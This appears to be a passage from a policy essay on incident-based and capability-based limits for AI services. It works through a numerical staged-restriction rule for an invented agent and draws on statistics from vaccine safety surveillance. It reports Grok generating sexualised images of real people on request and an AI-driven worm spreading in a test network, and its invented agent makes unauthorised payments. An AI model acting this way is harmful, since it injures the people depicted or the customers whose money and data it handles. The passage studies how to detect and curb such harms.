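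The value of such a delay depends on the size of the disaster and on how much the delay reduces its probability. The delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least 1.7 percentage points to outweigh 17,000 deaths. For human extinction, a reduction of about one in 500,000 would be enough, even without counting future generations. A supporter of early limits can reply that the risk is surely larger than that. An opponent can answer that nobody can measure such a small probability, and that the same calculation would justify almost any restriction. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides, and more incident data would do little to settle it.

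Competition also weakens limits that a company imposes on itself. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause by one would mostly hand its customers to the others. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all, and points out that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

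Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or release when safeguards have not kept up with capabilities. Lifland supports giving it that power but expects its judgements to be disputed, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature to show when safeguards are good enough. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could check compliance with a cap without deciding whether any particular model is safe, but the cap would also slow harmless research.

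### Different rules for different harms

Limits triggered by incident counts suit small, reversible harms, while limits triggered by capability suit catastrophic ones. Suppose a regulator needs about ten incidents to tell a real change from chance. Ten mistaken refunds by a customer service agent cost very little, and the company can reverse them. But it would be indefensible to wait for ten releases of an engineered virus in order to measure their rate reliably.

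| | Frequent, milder harms | Rare, severe or irreversible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Mistaken refunds, deleted files | Help with biological weapons, stolen weights, loss of control |
| Tighten when | The incident rate passes a trigger | Tests find the ability, or cannot rule it out, and safeguards are inadequate |
| Loosen when | The rate stays below a lower trigger | Safeguards pass tests that outsiders set in advance |

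Many models would need both rules. A model that helps with small frauds every day might also be able to shut down a power grid, and a falling fraud rate would not show that the grid was any safer. A good incident record should therefore never be a reason to loosen a capability limit. Incidents should still count as a reason to tighten one, because a near miss involving a model that passed its tests is evidence that the tests missed something.

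These limits can be narrow. If tests show that a model can help design a virus, its developer can filter those answers or reserve them for approved laboratories, as the 2023 toolkit allows, without restricting other work. A false alarm would then do much less harm. Such limits work against misuse of a hosted model, but not against theft of the weights, since a thief can remove the filter. A limit on perplexity cannot be this narrow, because it restricts a model's general ability to predict text, regardless of its use.

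## A staged limit on a hosted AI service, worked with numbers

Incident counts suit harms that are frequent and mostly reversible. An AI agent that handles email, files and payments for small businesses can cause such harms, for example by deleting a folder or paying the wrong supplier. The rule below would limit such an agent in steps. The service and all its figures are invented, with the figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

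### The service and the rule

The agent runs on its provider's computers and completes 10 million tasks a month, where a month means four weeks. A serious incident is an action that the customer did not authorise and that loses them data or more than $1,000. A near miss is an attempt at such an action that a confirmation screen, a backup or an alert employee stops in time. Normally the service has one serious incident and 100 near misses a month.

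The indicator is the number of near misses per million tasks over four weeks, which is normally 10.

| Restriction level | Who can use the agent | Tasks a month | Tighten to this level when the indicator reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | 10 million | n/a |
| Rate-limited | Anyone, up to a daily cap | 5 million | 13 |
| Verified customers only | Customers whose identity the provider has checked | 1 million | 20 |
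| Suspended | Nobody, apart from the provider's testers | 0 | 40 |

An auditor reviews the indicator every week. The four-week window ends a week before each review, to leave time for late reports. One week is enough only because the figures come from the provider's own logs. News reports take longer, and so can reports filed under a 15-day legal deadline.

The limits can tighten at any review, by more than one level if necessary. There is no minimum stay at a level before tightening, because Austin had to break its own 14-day minimum when Omicron arrived. The limits loosen one level at a time, after at least five weeks at the current level, so that the whole window covers use under that level. Before they loosen, the indicator must be at 11 or below, and the agent must pass outside tests of the fault that caused the restriction. If the provider supplies no usable figures for two reviews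 in a row, the limits tighten by one level.

### Why near misses set the level

Serious incidents are what the rule is meant to prevent, but there are too few of them to steer by. If incidents happen independently at an average of m a month, the chance of exactly k in one month follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose a fault doubles the average from one serious incident a month to two.

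| Serious incidents in a month | Chance when the average is 1 | Chance when the average is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.3% |

With a trigger of four, the limits would tighten by mistake in 1.9% of normal months, or about once every four years. But after the fault appeared, they would have only a 14% chance of tightening each month, so on average the fault would last seven months and cause 14 serious incidents before they did. A trigger of three would raise that monthly chance to 32%, but would cause a false alarm about once a year.

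Near misses are 100 times as common. With an average of 100 per window, the same formula gives a 0.2% chance of 130 or more. If the average doubles to 200, the chance of a count below 130 is less than one in a million. Near-miss counts vary less in proportion to their average because the typical random variation in a Poisson count is the square root of its average, which is 100% of an average of 1 but only 10% of an average of 100.

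Each weekly review is another chance for a false alarm, so the monthly risk of one could be as high as 0.9%. The trigger would catch a rise from 100 to 150 in 96% of reviews, but a rise to 120 in only 19%.

A smaller service could not use the same trigger. With 1 million tasks a month, it would normally have ten near misses, and 13 or more would occur by chance in 21% of windows.

After a sudden doubling, the window fills gradually with data from the worse period. It contains about 125 near misses after one week and 150 after two. The second week's data will therefore probably set off the trigger, but the auditor doesn't see that data until the end of the third week. The total delay is about three weeks, plus perhaps a day for the provider to apply the cap.

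### How near misses can mislead

The near-miss count can fall while harm rises. In a normal month the agent attempts 101 unauthorised actions, and the safeguards stop all but one. If the safeguards weaken and let 10% through, the service has about 91 near misses and ten serious incidents. The indicator falls from 10 to 9.1, which looks like an improvement, even though serious incidents have risen tenfold.

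Near misses also come in clusters, which makes false alarms more common than the Poisson formula predicts. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations in which the chatbot Grok generated an image. In 1,526 confirmed cases, Grok complied with a user's request for a sexualised image of a person. Nine users accounted for a fifth of these cases. If the agent's near misses always came in groups of five, the chance of 130 or more in a normal window would be 11% instead of 0.2%. The auditor could count at most one near miss per customer each week, but would then miss a fault that repeatedly hit the same customer.

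An incident count can rise because detection has improved, even if the service is no more dangerous. Researchers setting up the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that looks for side effects in health records, met this problem in an early trial. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because hospitals and clinics had become better at collecting data. If the agent's provider improved its monitoring and found 40% more near misses, the count would rise from 100 to 140 and the limits would tighten. The provider could avoid this by running the new monitor over old logs to recalculate the normal rate.

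### A slower check on serious incidents

Near-miss counts can be misleading, so the rule needs a separate check on serious incidents. Repeating that check every month makes a false alarm more likely. If the trigger is four serious incidents in a month, a normal service has a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 months.

Vaccine researchers face the same difficulty when they look every week for rare side effects. Kulldorff and colleagues published a solution in 2011, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. It compares the total number of events since monitoring began, c, with the number expected at the normal rate, μ. Whenever c is larger than μ, the researchers calculate

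LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c / μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the normal rate does. The test gives a signal when the LLR reaches a critical value, which the researchers set in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is 5%.

Exact critical values appear in a paper by Kulldorff and Silva (2015), *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. They recommend waiting for at least three to six events before any signal, and suggest four if a researcher wants a single figure. For a minimum of four events, and monitoring that ends once 20 would normally be expected, the critical value is 3.18. For the invented service, that means 20 months of monitoring and the following limits:

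| Months since monitoring began | Serious incidents expected | Total that gives a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 | 33 |

If the true rate has been double the normal one from the start, the sequential test detects it about 94% of the time, after 6.6 months on average. The monthly trigger of four is roughly as fast and as likely to catch the doubling within 20 months, but the sequential test cuts the risk of a false alarm from 32% to 5%. If the rate is triple the normal one, the test gives a signal after between two and three months. Under the agent rule, a signal tightens the limits by one level, regardless of the near-miss count.

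The test needs a reliable figure for the normal rate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* first estimated how often each condition occurred without vaccination, then tested for an excess every month. A new AI service has no history from which to estimate a normal rate. Its regulator would have to either use the first few months as a baseline, which might include a fault present from the start, or choose a tolerable rate.

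Sequential tests also assume that figures already tested will not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. Late reports break that assumption. Vaccine researchers partly solve this by grouping side effects by the date of the dose and waiting until the period of risk has passed. The auditor could similarly assign each incident to the date of the task that caused it, and leave out tasks too recent for their effects to show.

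### When the limits can loosen

A provider that has repaired a fault will want to point to a period without serious incidents. The rule of three shows how little a short period proves. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

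If each use has a probability p of causing an incident, the probability of no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

At the rate-limited level, the service handles 5 million tasks a month, so a month without a serious incident shows that the rate is below 0.6 per million, which is still six times the normal rate of 0.1. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 would take 30 million tasks without a serious incident, or six months at this level. A service running at exactly the normal rate would average three serious incidents in that many tasks and would pass only 5% of the time. Requiring no serious incidents would therefore keep most repaired services restricted.

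Counting near misses shows much sooner whether a repair has worked. At the rate-limited level, a fully repaired service has a 78% chance of meeting the loosening threshold in any one window, while a service with twice the normal rate of near misses almost never meets it. When only verified customers have access, there are fewer tasks to judge by, and the chances are 70% for the repaired service and 2% for the other.

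Verified customers may also be more careful than the public, so a low incident rate among them could be due to their care rather than the repair. The auditor can reduce this bias by comparing the same customers before and after the repair. Loosening the limits one level at a time provides a further test, because the first customers to return after the verified stage still have a daily cap.

A suspended service has no indicator, so the first step back, to verified customers, has to depend entirely on the outside tests.

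### Harm that scales with use

Most of this agent's incidents, like Waymo's entries into closed lanes, do not cause further ones. If a fault doubles the monthly average to 200 near misses and two serious incidents, halving use brings the average back to about 100 near misses and one serious incident. A three-week delay in halving use allows about 0.75 more serious incidents than the normal rate would, and a six-week delay about 1.5 more.

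The cap would bring the count back to 100, which would seem to justify lifting the restriction if the auditor watched only the count. Use would then double, the count would return to 200, and the limits would have to tighten again. A rule based on the rate avoids this cycle because the rate stays at 20 per million until engineers repair the fault.

Halving use halves harm only if harm is spread evenly across users, and often it is not. In the Grok data, 839 users accounted for the 1,526 confirmed cases. Blocking each of them after their first case would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, if none had come back under a new account. The main argument for verification is that it makes blocks harder to evade while letting careful customers keep working.

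### Harm that spreads by copying

Some AI harms do lead to more of the same. A person who sees a fake image may ask for another like it, a fraudster may copy a trick that worked for someone else, and malicious software can copy itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that spread to about 20 of 33 machines in a sealed test network in a week. The worm used an open-weight model, so no limit on a hosted service could have affected it.

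For such harms, a three-week delay multiplies the weekly count by about 2.2 (1.3³) if cases grow by 30% a week, and by 8 if they double every week. Restrictions also do more good against these harms than against mistaken payments. If each case leads to 1.8 others and a cap halves that to 0.9, the outbreak shrinks and eventually dies out.

Casella derived that an epidemic can be controlled only if the total delay is less than 0.225 of the doubling time. This limit applies only to harms that spread like an epidemic. If cases double every 180 days, the auditor can take about 40 days to respond, so the three-week delay is within the limit. If they double every seven days, the limit is 1.6 days. With its three-week delay, the agent rule as written could control only a harm that took at least 93 days to double.

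The best-measured example of such growth is probably the spread of fake sexual images made with Grok on the social network X. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns the company behind Grok, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They estimate conservatively that 41% of the later images were sexualised pictures of women.

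If growth had been steady, a 14-fold rise from one nine-day period to the next would mean a doubling time of about 2.4 days. Earlier counts give a similar figure. Reporters at The Quint, searching by hand, traced the trend to one successful request on 17 December and found hundreds by 30 December. Growth from one to about 256 in those 13 days would take eight doublings, or one every 1.6 days.

Both estimates are rough, because the larger totals include harmless images and a hand search misses many requests. Musk's post also reached a huge audience at once, so much of the rise may have come from that one event rather than from users copying each other. Still, at a doubling time of 2.4 days, continuous steering would require a total delay of at most 13 hours. X's restriction to paying users came on 8 January, eight days after the post.

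The wait was not due to a lack of data. Grok was posting an average of about 20,000 images an hour, so a sample from one afternoon would have shown the problem. For a harm that grows this fast, the agent rule would need an hourly count and a separate trigger for one strong restriction. That trigger would have to be low enough to allow for overshoot.

The same harm can stop growing without disappearing. X tightened its limits again in mid-January. From 19 February to 27 March, Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases in about 3% of image conversations. The daily share varied, with one peak just above 6%, but cases continued throughout. By then the abuse looked more like a harm that scales with use, for which a weekly review may be fast enough. The data cover only public posts, and in January users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

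### Growing use and new versions

If use of the agent grew by 10% a month and the near-miss rate stayed constant, the expected count would rise from 100 to 133 in three months. That would trip a trigger of 130 near misses, even though the agent was no more dangerous.

Using the rate avoids that false alarm but puts no cap on total harm. If use rose tenfold at the same rate, the agent would cause ten serious incidents a month instead of one, and the limits would not tighten. A regulator that cared about the total would also need a ceiling on the number of serious incidents, which would force the provider to make each task safer as use grew.

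A new model version can change the incident rate overnight. Infections usually grow over days or weeks, so a forecaster can extend the curve. But a forecaster couldn't tell from the old version's record that its replacement makes three times as many unauthorised payments. If every customer received the new version at once, the weekly count of near misses would jump from 25 to 75. The limits would probably tighten two weeks later, after about 150 near misses and one or two serious incidents.

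The provider can reduce the damage by giving the new version a fifth of the tasks for a week. At the normal rate, those 500,000 tasks would produce five near misses. A trigger of 12 near misses would go off by chance about 0.5% of the time and catch a tripled rate 82% of the time. If it went off, the provider could return everyone to the old version, removing the cause without restricting any customer.

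However, the same one-week trial would detect a doubled rate only 30% of the time. Running it for four weeks on a fifth of the tasks, with a trigger of 34, would raise that to about 85%. But a provider that released a new version every month would then replace each one just as its trial ended.
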